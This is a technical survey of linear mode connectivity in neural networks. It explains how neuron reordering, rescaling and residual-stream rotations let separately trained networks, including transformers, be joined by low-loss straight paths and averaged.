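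Swapping the two hidden units of the second network swaps the rows of its W₁, which changes the sign of the determinant. Its W₁ is now a rotation by 90 degrees and its W₂ is the reverse rotation. Gradually rotating the first network's W₁ from 0 to 90 degrees, while rotating its W₂ the opposite way, keeps the product equal to the identity and so gives a zero-loss path between the two networks. In a network with l layers, the signs of l − 1 determinants distinguish the 2^(l−1) pieces of the solution set. Reordering the units in each hidden layer in turn can correct every sign, so any two solutions are connected after suitable reordering. Each hidden layer needs at least two units, because a single unit has nothing to swap with.

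Two solutions can be connected after reordering without being linearly connected. On the straight line from the identity to the rotated solution, the product W₂W₁ shrinks to half the identity at the midpoint, where the loss is 0.5. The barrier was 1 before the swap, so the best reordering only halves it. Under mild conditions, the arbitrarily high straight-line barriers that Zhao and colleagues construct can also remain after the best reordering of the last hidden layer.

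Reordering units does not always move a solution to a different piece. The permutation that cycles three units has determinant +1, so in a linear network of width three a continuous path connects a solution to its cycled copy. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) proves a formula for the number of pieces in linear networks of any widths. Let r be the width of the narrowest layer, counting the input and output, which is also the highest rank that the product of the weight matrices can have. If the target product has rank r, the number of pieces is 2ᵏ, where k is the number of hidden layers with exactly r units. If its rank is lower, there is only one piece. The formula gives two pieces for the one-unit network f(x) = abx, where k = 1, and one piece for the two-unit network, where k = 0.

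### What the copies do to counting

Often every solution has the same number of these copies, so they don't affect which kinds of solution are most common. Suppose a layer of 512 tanh units has three loophole solutions for every intended one, counting each function once. If no solution has redundant units, each one appears 2⁵¹² × 512! times, about 4.7 × 10¹³²⁰, and the ratio is still three to one. Training is also equally likely to find any of the copies. The usual random starting weights do not favor any order of the neurons, and gradient-based training treats reordered networks the same way, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*.

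The factor does not cancel when one kind of solution needs fewer units than the other. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* gives exact counts for smooth activation functions without sign or scaling symmetries. In a layer of four units, a function that needs all four has 4! = 24 copies, each an isolated point, while a function that needs only three has 60, each a flat piece with at least one dimension. In 24 of these flat pieces, one unit has zero output weights, and in the other 36, two units have identical input weights.

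The dimensions matter more than the difference between 24 and 60. In a weight space with D dimensions, the volume within a small distance δ of an isolated point is proportional to δᴰ, while for a flat piece with k dimensions it is proportional to δ^(D−k). As δ shrinks, solutions that leave units unused therefore take up a growing share of the volume near solutions. This favors a loophole over the intended behavior if the loophole takes fewer neurons, and the intended behavior if it takes fewer.

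However, training may not find solutions in proportion to their volume. When five-unit networks were trained to copy a four-unit network, only some of 50 random starts reached zero loss, even though four units were enough. Networks with 45 units consistently reached zero loss.

Rescaling is an intermediate case. It adds one free dimension for every active ReLU unit, whatever function the solution computes, but the resulting curves can differ in length. In the two-weight network, if both weights are positive and at most 10, a can range from 0.1 to 10 when ab = 1, but only from 0.4 to 10 when ab = 4.

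Redundant units also make it harder to infer what a network computes from its internal activity. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies a common measure of this activity, a matrix that records how similarly the hidden layer responds to each pair of inputs. Reordering units leaves the matrix unchanged. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes how much it contributes to the matrix, and adding a group of units whose outputs cancel contributes activity that has no effect on the function. In small ReLU networks that compute exclusive-or, rescaling and adding units were enough to make the matrices of two networks with exactly the same function nearly uncorrelated. Networks with different functions could also have highly correlated matrices.

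The range of possible similarities grows with width, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. Theiss and colleagues also show that choosing the smallest weights that give the function can remove this variation, as in their exclusive-or examples. Training with a penalty on large weights might therefore make such comparisons more reliable, although it may not find the smallest weights.

### Symmetries that hold only on the data

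All the symmetries so far preserve the network's output on every input. They cannot turn an intended solution into a loophole solution, because the two must give different outputs on at least some inputs. The survey by Zhao and colleagues also describes data-dependent symmetries, which preserve the output only on a given set of inputs.

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in training x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the target is their common value. Every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then fits the training data perfectly, so the straight line from (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) to (0, 1) has no loss barrier. But the models at the two ends disagree on every input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

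Bürgin and colleagues study the same effect inside a network, where a layer's inputs usually vary in far fewer directions than the layer has input values. A unit with no connection to one pixel of an image may still be able to recover that pixel's brightness from neighboring pixels. In their smallest example, all inputs have the form (p, εp, q, εq), where ε is a small fixed number. One unit is connected only to the first and fourth values, and the other only to the second and third. Because their connections differ, swapping the units is not an exact symmetry. But as long as ε is not zero, each can compute any weighted sum of p and q, so they can exchange roles on this data.

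The exchange requires larger weights. With ε = 0.1, the unit connected to the fourth value needs a weight of 10 to receive q at full strength, while the other unit needs a weight of only 1. Training that favors small weights will therefore tend to give each unit the role it can fill with smaller weights. The units respond differently to an input that breaks the pattern, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). A unit that gets p from the first value with weight 1 receives a signal of 1, and a unit that gets p from the second value with weight 10 receives 0.

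Bürgin and colleagues tested how far the data can restore a symmetry that the architecture lacks. They trained networks with 64 hidden units in which some input weights stayed frozen at random values, the same in every run. The frozen weights make each unit distinct and rule out exact reordering. If units kept the same roles across runs, the straight line between two trained networks should have a low barrier. On artificial data that varied in 32 directions, training accuracy at the midpoint was only 6.1 percentage points below the average of the two trained networks. The drop was 15.7 points with 8 directions and 46.4 with 2. When the data varies in only two directions, only the part of the frozen weights that acts along those directions matters. With 64 units, some units are nearly the same in this part, so they can swap roles with little effect.

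These figures come from only two pairs of networks per setting, but experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest the same pattern. When the frozen weights were all zero, the straight-line barrier was high, as in ordinary networks, and neuron matching reduced it about as well. Reordering the neurons in these networks could not leave the function exactly the same, but the neurons were still largely interchangeable on the data the networks were given.

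## Straight paths after neuron matching: the conjecture, the methods and the results

When two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, reordering one to match the other removes the barrier between them. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that reordering usually works for separately trained networks too, leaving almost no barrier on the straight line between two SGD solutions.

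### What the conjecture claims

The informal version of the conjecture is that most solutions SGD finds belong to a set S, and that the neurons of each network in S can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of the reordered networks. In the formal version, there is a width h such that any feedforward network at least that wide has a set S that contains SGD's solution with high probability, and a rule Q that assigns a reordering to each solution in S. For any θ₁ and θ₂ in S, the barrier between θ₁ reordered by Q(θ₁) and the original θ₂ must be close to zero.

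Taken literally, the formal version makes reordering unnecessary, because Q(θ₁) does not depend on θ₂. SGD is equally likely to reach any ordering of the same network, so it is natural to assume that S contains every reordering of its members. The reordered θ₁ then has a low-loss line to every network in S. Undoing the reordering at both ends of each line leaves the barrier unchanged and only exchanges members of S for one another, so the original θ₁ must also have a low-loss line to every network in S. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that the formal version is stronger than the claim people usually quote and does not match the illustration published with it, which shows separate basins that reordering brings together. Most later experiments test the informal version or something weaker.

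Entezari and colleagues considered only reorderings, not rescalings, because SGD tends to balance the sizes of a ReLU unit's input and output weights and so usually reaches one particular scaling.

They prove a limited version for networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units and random, untrained weights. For a given input, the units of one network can be reordered so that the gap between the averaged network's output and the average of the two networks' outputs shrinks like h^(−1/(2d+4)), where d is the number of input values. For MNIST images, with d = 784, halving this gap takes about 10⁴⁷³ times as many units, so the theorem shows how averaging could work but gives little information about networks of practical width.

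They first measured barriers before reordering any neurons. For networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the barrier on the training data was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, it was between 0.84 and 0.90 on three ten-class datasets. These figures appear to be increases in error rate, so 0.9 would mean random guessing. In shallow networks, the barrier grew with width until the network was just large enough to fit the training data, and then fell. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly, and widening VGG-16 or ResNet-18 made no visible difference.

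Testing the conjecture directly means searching for the right order of the neurons. Trying every order is feasible only up to about 16 hidden neurons, which have 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, so Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, a randomized search. It hardly lowered the barriers when they reordered five networks at once. It worked better with two networks and removed the barrier completely for MNIST networks with one hidden layer, but it did not help much in deeper networks on harder data.

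They also tested the conjecture indirectly. They made copies of one trained network with randomly reordered neurons, which satisfy the conjecture by construction, and compared the barriers between these copies with the barriers between separately trained networks. Over more than 3,000 trained networks, the two kinds of barrier varied in nearly the same way with width, depth and dataset. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, object that this would also happen if the solutions fell into many unrelated families, with high barriers both within and between families. The objection seems logically right to me, since a high barrier between two copies looks the same as a high barrier between two unrelated networks. Only a method that finds the right order of the neurons can tell these cases apart.

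### How to match neurons

An early method is the optimal transport fusion of Sidak Pal Singh and Martin Jaggi (2020). Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one arrangement to another while minimizing the total distance moved, weighted by the amount of material. The method uses it to match the neurons of network B to those of network A, where the distance between two neurons is the difference between their input weights or between their activations (their outputs on a sample of inputs). The matching is soft, meaning that it may divide one neuron of B among several neurons of A. The method goes through the network once, starting at the first hidden layer and using the result from each layer to match the next, and then averages the weights.

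Ainsworth and colleagues instead require a one-to-one matching, so the reordered network computes exactly the same function as before. They propose three ways to find this matching.

Activation matching records the output of every neuron in a layer on the training examples, for both networks. It then finds the order of B's neurons that minimizes the total squared difference between their outputs and those of A's neurons, or equivalently maximizes the sum of the inner products between matched neurons' outputs. This is a linear assignment problem, which means choosing one entry from each row and column of a table of scores so that the total is as high as possible. Standard algorithms solve it exactly and quickly, and each layer is a separate problem.

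Weight matching uses the weights instead of the activations, so it needs no data. The table shows two example networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. It lists each hidden neuron's two input weights followed by its output weight.

| Neuron | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1; 1) | (3, 1; 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0; −1) | (2, 1; 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 2; 1) | (−1, 2; 2) |

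The score for a pair is the inner product of the two lists. For A1 and B1 it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 8.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| A2 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| A3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Taking the highest score first pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. This leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 17. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 7 + 5 + 7 = 19, the highest total of the six possible orders. Swapping B's first two neurons therefore lowers the squared distance between the networks from 12 to 8. The squared distance between the input weights is 2 with or without the swap, so the whole reduction comes from the output weights.

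With more than one hidden layer, the scores in each layer depend on the order chosen in the neighboring layers. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best combination of orders is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time), and so is getting within a constant factor of the best. Their algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
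2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed. Score each pair of neurons on its input and output weights, as in the example.
3. Solve the assignment problem and reorder that layer.
4. Repeat with the other layers, in random order, until nothing changes.

The algorithm never increases the distance between the networks, so it always stops, though not necessarily at the best neuron order. It took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 194 seconds for a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width.

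Weight matching works better when it goes through the layers repeatedly. In one of Ainsworth and colleagues' examples, two small linear networks, A and B, both output almost exactly their input. Their first-layer weights are identical, so a method that goes through the layers once and looks only at the incoming weights leaves the first layer as it is. But the signal runs through the first neuron of each layer in A and the second in B, so the average of the two networks outputs only half the input. Weight matching swaps the neurons in both layers, and the average then works. For two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, weight matching gave an averaged network with 51% accuracy, against about 7% when limited to a single pass and 1.4% for optimal transport fusion. On a smaller VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, weight matching was only slightly ahead of optimal transport fusion, with 86.6% against 86.0%.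 Ainsworth and colleagues, who developed weight matching, made these comparisons themselves, although the VGG-11 test used Singh and Jaggi's own trained networks.

The third method searches for the order of B's neurons that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint of the line. An order can't change by a small amount, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply. The method therefore keeps an extra set of weights that it can adjust freely. At each step it finds the reordering of B closest to these free weights, computes the loss halfway between A and that reordering, and applies the resulting gradient to the free weights as if they had been used in place of the reordering. This technique is called a straight-through estimator. The method gave the lowest barriers of the three, though by a fairly small margin, and was by far the slowest.

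### Why averaged weights can average features

Even well-matched neurons differ, and averaging them weakens their signals. Suppose two matched neurons receive the same inputs, and their summed inputs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.4. The averaged neuron's summed input has (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70%, of the original variance. With no correlation, it has 50%. Later layers weaken the signals further, a problem known as variance collapse.

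Collapse is especially harmful in networks with batch normalization, which divides each neuron's signal by a stored estimate of its spread. After averaging, these estimates are too large. REPAIR, a 2022 method by Keller Jordan and co-workers, shifts and rescales each neuron of the averaged network so that its mean and spread match the averages for the two original neurons. In a network with batch normalization, recomputing the stored estimates by passing some training data through the averaged network has a similar effect. Ainsworth and colleagues recommend this and did it in their ImageNet experiment. They avoided the problem in their CIFAR experiments by using layer normalization, which standardizes across the neurons of a layer and keeps no stored estimates.

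The best case is that each layer of the averaged network outputs the average of what the two original networks output at that layer. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) introduces this property under the name layerwise linear feature connectivity. To see when it holds, let W be a layer's weights and z the signals entering it, with subscripts for networks A and B. If the property holds up to this layer, the averaged network computes

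½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The last two terms are cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other's signals. If their sum equals the sum of the first two, the result is ½(W_A z_A + W_B z_B), the average of what the two networks compute. This condition, called commutativity, is equivalent to (W_A − W_B)(z_A − z_B) = 0, so it holds approximately when the weights are close. Weight matching makes the weights as close as it can.

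The ReLU must also preserve the average, a condition called weak additivity. If two matched neurons have summed inputs of 2 and 4, their outputs average 3, and ReLU(3) = 3. If the summed inputs are 2 and −4, their outputs average 1, but the averaged neuron outputs ReLU(−1) = 0. The condition therefore holds when matched neurons are active on the same inputs.

When both conditions hold in every layer, the averaged network outputs the average of the two networks' outputs. The usual losses are convex in the output, so the averaged network's loss is at most the average of the two networks' losses, and the barrier is zero.

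### Results, conditions and failures

On MNIST, all three of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, weight matching left a barrier for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at their usual widths. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider, and it reached zero for a ResNet-20 with 32 times the usual width. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so this network has about 280 million weights, for 50,000 training images. According to Ito and colleagues, VGG-16 needed four times its usual width. On ImageNet, weight matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks of ordinary width by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues expect wider networks to do better there, but did not test this.

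The barrier after matching may not fall steadily with width. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu study two-layer ReLU networks that learn to copy another network. They find that as the learner gets wider, the barrier falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

Matching can also join networks trained on different data. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100 and trained one ResNet-20 on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% from the other 50, and a second with these proportions reversed. After weight matching, averaging their weights gave a network with lower test loss than either, but not higher accuracy. Averaging the two networks' outputs worked better still.

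Ainsworth and colleagues list a few ordinary cases in which matching fails. It fails for narrow networks, networks early in training, and VGG networks on MNIST. It also fails for simple MNIST networks when SGD's learning rate is too low or when the learning rate of Adam (a common variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight) is too high. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design in which many filters each read a single channel, has few permutation symmetries and is also hard to match. The researchers stress that a suitable order of neurons may exist even when the search fails to find one.

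In one example, no matching of neurons gives a straight low-loss path between two networks. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square from −1 to 1, and the label is positive if x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units. In network A, the first layer checks x₂ and passes x₁ on for the second layer to check. In network B, the first layer checks x₁ and passes x₂ on instead. Both networks output −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) everywhere on the square, so they compute the same function and classify every point correctly.

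Without reordering, the weights of the two networks cancel exactly at the midpoint, so the averaged network outputs −1 for every input and labels the whole square negative. Reordering can swap neurons only within a layer, so it cannot move a check from one layer to another. None of the four possible reorderings gives a low-loss line.

Ainsworth and colleagues set these weights by hand, so the example does not contradict a conjecture about SGD solutions. It shows that the conjecture needs its restriction to SGD, because even two networks that compute the same function can be impossible to match. It also suggests that trained networks could fail to match if different runs put the same step of a computation in different layers.

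### One reordering for many networks

The informal conjecture requires more than joining two networks by a low-loss line, because the same reorderings must work for every pair in S. Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak from strong connectivity. Weak connectivity means that for any networks A and B, some reordering of B has a low-loss line to A, and the reordering may be different for each pair. Strong connectivity means that each network has a single reordering such that all the reordered networks have low-loss lines to one another. Averaging three or more networks without further training requires strong connectivity. Sharma and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments support only the weak claim.

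Sharma and colleagues tested the strong claim with three separately trained networks, A, B and C. They matched A to C and B to C, then measured the barrier between the reordered A and B. If strong connectivity held and the matching found the right orders, that barrier should vanish. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it fell as the networks got wider, but it stayed much higher than the barrier after matching A and B directly. They took the trend as support for strong connectivity in very wide networks. The test cannot show whether the remaining barrier is real or comes from matching errors, which add up when A and B are matched through a third network.

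Ainsworth and colleagues had already averaged many networks at once by matching each network in turn to the average of the others and repeating until nothing changed. For five MNIST networks, the merged network had a test loss of 0.073, against 0.111 to 0.153 for the originals, but its test accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.3% against about 98.6%. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticizes matching to this average, which usually has a high loss before the networks are matched and so need not be near any solution. It instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, so eight networks take three rounds.

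A single reordering can work for two whole training runs. Sharma and colleagues matched two VGG-16 networks at the end of training and applied the same reordering to earlier snapshots of one of them. The error barrier between snapshots from the same point in training fell from about 70% to between 3% and 8% throughout. They call such pairs "essentially" connected, although these barriers exceed Frankle and colleagues' threshold of two percentage points. Weight matching applied directly to the snapshots failed before about epoch 80, even though a good reordering existed.

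In 2024, Ankit Sonthalia and co-workers proposed the star-domain conjecture, which requires only one solution, the star model, to have a low-loss straight line to some reordering of every other solution. This is weaker than weak connectivity, under which every solution is a star model. The two-weight network f(x) = abx has a star-shaped solution set when its target is 0 instead of 1. The loss is then (ab)², and the solutions are the two axes of the plane, a = 0 and b = 0. The origin has a zero-loss line to every solution, but the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (½, ½), where the loss is 1/16.

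Garipov and colleagues train a separate bend for each pair of networks in their one-bend chains. A star model would serve as the bend for all pairs, after their neurons are reordered. Sharma and colleagues' three-network result is consistent with this, with C as the center and A and B as two arms, but matching errors could also produce that result.

### Wide networks that need no matching

Researchers usually explain the role of width by saying that wider networks have more possible neuron orderings and so a better chance of a good match. Ito and colleagues trained very wide networks and averaged them without matching. The table gives the barriers they measured at the midpoint, in percentage points of accuracy and in loss after calibration, which rescales the output scores by a constant. They chose the constant on 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the rest.

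| Network and data | Width | Accuracy barrier, unmatched | Accuracy barrier, matched | Loss barrier, unmatched | Loss barrier, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.013 | −0.003 |
| Three hidden layers, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0.056 | 0.155 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 | 0.066 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 | 0.087 | 0.173 |

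The unmatched networks have the lower barrier in three of the four rows, but this does not show that matching does harm. The spreads are wide (1.5 points either way for the unmatched ResNet-20 and 2.9 for the matched one), and Ito and colleagues' own appendix describes matching as tending to lower barriers at every width. The matched ResNet-20 also has a higher barrier here than in Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, where it was zero at the same width. Ito and colleagues trained differently, using batch normalization and a weight decay (the penalty on large weights) six times as strong. The robust finding is that the unmatched barriers are small at these widths, and that randomly reordering the neurons of both networks before averaging them also leaves the accuracy high.

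Their explanation starts from the same product of averaged weights and averaged signals as before. In their wide networks, each network's weights hardly respond to the other's signals, so the cross terms W_A z_B and W_B z_A nearly vanish. This leaves ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B), the sum of the two networks' signals at a quarter of their strength. Each further layer halves it again, so after ℓ layers the averaged network's output is (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two networks' outputs.

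In the two-unit linear network, the solutions a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (0, 1) both output x. Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs exactly x/2, which is (½)² times the sum of the two solutions' outputs.

This shrinking is why Ito and colleagues need calibration. With four layers of weights, the averaged network's scores are one eighth of the average of the two networks' scores. If the correct class in a two-class problem leads by 8 points in both original networks, each has a loss of about 0.0003. In the averaged network, the correct class leads by 1 point and the loss is 0.31. Multiplying the scores by 8 restores the original loss. Without calibration, the straight line between the unmatched networks has a loss barrier even at large width, so the finding holds only if the barrier is measured by accuracy or calibrated loss.

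Low-rank weight matrices, which respond to only a few independent directions of their input, could explain why the cross terms vanish. Two separately trained networks that each use few directions in a very wide layer are unlikely to use the same ones. Few neurons in these layers are strongly active, and the two networks' sets of strongly active neurons overlap less as width grows. A neuron that is active in A is therefore usually almost inactive in B, so the ReLU also acts separately on the two networks' signals.

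Weight decay encourages low rank, so Ito and colleagues repeated the experiments with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻³. The barriers became large. The cross terms no longer vanished and the ReLU no longer behaved additively, especially in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. This supports the explanation, although one sentence in the appendix describes the opposite effect of weight decay for sufficiently wide networks. With Sophia, an optimizer that uses information about the curvature of the loss, barriers also stayed clearly above zero at these widths for everything except MNIST.

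Ito and colleagues also considered whether wide networks simply have a flatter loss, so that moving far in any direction does little harm. When they moved a trained network in a random direction by the distance between two trained networks, its accuracy hardly changed if the network was at least moderately wide. However, the averaged network did not have a low loss without calibration, and it would have if flatness were the whole explanation.

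Matching and extreme width therefore produce flat lines for opposite reasons. Matching makes two networks' weights similar, so their features can be averaged. At extreme width, in Ito and colleagues' account, the weights are nearly orthogonal, and the averaged network runs both computations side by side. If that is right, a small barrier between two very wide networks is no evidence that they compute their answers similarly. The result at extreme width is also close to the literal reading of Entezari and colleagues' formal conjecture, in which no reordering is needed, with the large exception of calibration. The evidence so far covers image classifiers on small datasets, at widths far beyond ordinary practice.

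### Networks built without the symmetry

An alternative to matching neurons is to build networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* modifies standard architectures to remove most of their symmetries and reports straight low-loss paths between separately trained networks without matching. This suggests that interchangeable neurons cause much of the barrier in networks of more ordinary width, where Ito and colleagues' mechanism does not apply.

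Removing the symmetry from the architecture does not always remove it in practice. Bürgin and colleagues' networks with frozen weights still had high barriers when the data varied in only a few directions, so designs like this may work on one dataset and fail on another.

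## Separately trained transformers and language models

Neuron matching works fairly well on image classifiers built from fully connected or convolutional layers, but it leaves most of the barrier between two transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in place. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and image patches in a vision transformer. It keeps a vector of d numbers for each token. Every layer reads these vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, which contain ordinary neurons, process each token separately.

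*Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (Verma and Elbayad, 2024) matched pairs of MultiBERTs, versions of the language model BERT trained from different random seeds, by reordering units according to how strongly their activity was correlated. Attention heads with similar functions often had different positions in the two models, so the method matched whole heads as well as the units inside them. This worked better than ignoring the boundaries between heads or pairing heads by position, which left a loss barrier of 4.13.

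However, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that the same method hardly helped in other transformers. Between two small GPT-2 language models, it lowered the barrier only from 4.35 to 4.04. A language model's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity, so a barrier of 4.04 means perplexity somewhere on the line is about 57 times as high as at the ends. Theus and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to symmetries in transformers that reordering does not cover.

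### Symmetries that reordering misses

The activation function is what generally rules out mixing the neurons of a hidden layer, but the residual stream has none of its own. The only nonlinear step that acts directly on it is normalization, which rescales each token's vector before a layer reads it. In its simplest form, RMSNorm, this step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result:

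RMSNorm(XG) = RMSNorm(X)G

Here X has one row per token and G is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. The equation fails for ReLU. Rotating (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3), but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−4, 3).

Transformers usually have learned normalization settings that prevent the residual stream from being rotated without changing the model's output. A gain γ multiplies each entry of the vector by its own factor, so it singles out particular coordinates. The next weight matrix W can absorb the gain, because RMSNorm with gain γ followed by W equals plain RMSNorm followed by Diag(γ)W. LayerNorm, another common form, also subtracts the mean of the entries, and the matrices that write to the residual stream can do this in advance. Saleh Ashkboos and co-workers showed in 2024 that these conversions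 are exact. After the conversions, one can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by an orthogonal matrix G and every matrix that reads from it by Gᵀ. The two cancel, so the model computes the same function. All layers must share one G because they share one stream.

Suppose two models each have a residual stream with two coordinates. Model A writes two features along the axes, and model B writes them along the diagonals, rotated by 45 degrees. Each model reads its own features back perfectly. Without normalization, the average of their weights passes on only (1 + cos 45°)/2, or about 85%, of each feature. Swapping B's coordinates before averaging makes the result worse, because the average then passes on one combination of the features in full and loses the other entirely. Rotating B back by 45 degrees makes the two models identical.

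An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares each token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to pass on. With h heads of size d_h, the attention layer computes

MHA(X) = Σᵢ softmax( XW_Q,ᵢ (XW_K,ᵢ)ᵀ / √d_h ) XW_V,ᵢ W_O,ᵢ

where softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer adds up its heads, so their order makes no difference. Each head also has symmetries of its own. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and therefore every score, unchanged. Similarly, replacing W_V by W_V N and W_O by N⁻¹W_O leaves what the head writes unchanged for any invertible N.

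The model's position encoding can restrict M. Older models add a position vector to each token's input, which leaves all these symmetries in place. Many newer ones use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position. The score between tokens m and n contains the product W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance m − n. M cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance. Such matrices can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately, so a head of size 64 has 64 free numbers in M instead of 4,096.

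Tran, Bui and colleagues prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that an attention layer with rotary encoding has no other symmetries, outside exceptional weight settings. Rotary encoding does not restrict the symmetries of the value and output maps.

### Learning the transformation

Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to these symmetries. They solve exactly for the G that brings the two models' residual-stream weights closest together. They pair heads by comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which don't depend on M or N. They match feed-forward neurons by solving an assignment problem, as before.

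The second stage, called learned matching, uses the training loss. Both models' original weights stay fixed. Each step draws a mixing weight between 0.4 and 0.6, takes a weighted average of model A and the transformed model B, measures the average's loss on a batch of training data, and adjusts B's transformation to reduce it. The transformation stays within the symmetries, so B computes the same function throughout.

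They tested this on vision transformers and GPT-2 models with six layers each, which they trained from separate random starts. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching (Verma and Elbayad) | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
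| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of rotation. Allowing rotation removed the barrier completely for the vision models, but for GPT-2 it left a barrier that raises perplexity by about half.

Learned matching hardly changed the order of heads and neurons that weight matching had found. Most of the gain came from small corrections to the rotation. When learned matching started from the weight-matching solution, the vision models reached a zero barrier within one or two passes through the data, but without that starting point a barrier remained after 15 passes.

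An orthogonal transformation can also widen a model without changing its function. Theus and colleagues used this to interpolate linearly between a vision transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and one with a 512-dimensional stream. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and only the part of the line towards the larger model had no loss barrier.

### Pairs that share most of their weights

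Some evidence for straight paths in transformers comes from pairs in which only a few layers differ. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers in which several small networks, called experts, replace a feed-forward layer. A gate computes a score for each expert and uses the scores to weight the experts' outputs. The layer's output stays the same if the experts are reordered together with their scores, or if the same amount is added to every score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect the barrier either, so the method doesn't need to correct for it. The method pairs the experts by comparing either their gate weights or their internal weights, then matches the neurons inside each pair.

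On CIFAR-10, in transformers with two to six layers, matching the experts reduced the loss barrier to between about 4% and 11% of its unmatched value. Four experts have 24 possible orders, and a bad choice could leave the barrier nearly as high as with no matching. Barriers were also low on ImageNet and on language data. But in each experiment, the researchers put new, randomly initialized experts into an already trained transformer and trained only those experts. The two models being connected therefore had identical weights everywhere else, which is a much easier case than connecting two models trained from scratch.

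In a 2026 study of attention, Tran and colleagues reinitialized and retrained either only the first attention layer or all the attention layers, with the rest of the model frozen, and matching reliably gave low-loss lines. When they reinitialized the whole model, they found low-loss lines only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or on three large text datasets (WikiText-103, Enwik8 and the One Billion Word benchmark), even after trying many head orders and random seeds. They suggest that larger models and datasets make the loss landscape too complex for straight connections.

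Their matching method may also explain this failure, because it uses only the weights and does not rotate the residual stream. Tran and colleagues note that no one has characterized all the symmetries of a deep transformer across its layers, and that there is generally no way to certify that a matching is the best one.

### Models with billions of weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, report low barriers for models far larger than those in the earlier experiments. They also learn the transformation by minimizing the loss along the line, but they transform both models instead of one, and call this dual learned matching. The method starts from the weight matching solution and keeps its order of heads and neurons. Each step samples a point from anywhere on the line between the two transformed models, computes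 the loss there and adjusts both transformations. Each transformation includes a rotation and overall scaling of the residual stream and invertible maps inside each head.

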